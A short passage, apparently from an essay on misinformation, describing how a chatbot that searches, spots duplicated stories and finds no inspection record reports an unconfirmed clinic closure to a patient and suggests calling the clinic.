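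The remedies work better together. The chatbot searches first, recognises that the two stories are the same, and finds no inspection record. It tells the patient that a single unrated site reports a closure, that it couldn't confirm this, and that calling the clinic is the quickest way to check. The call takes two minutes. If the story had been true and the Courier had been the first to report it, the chatbot would have given the same doubtful reply, and the patient would still have needed to call.
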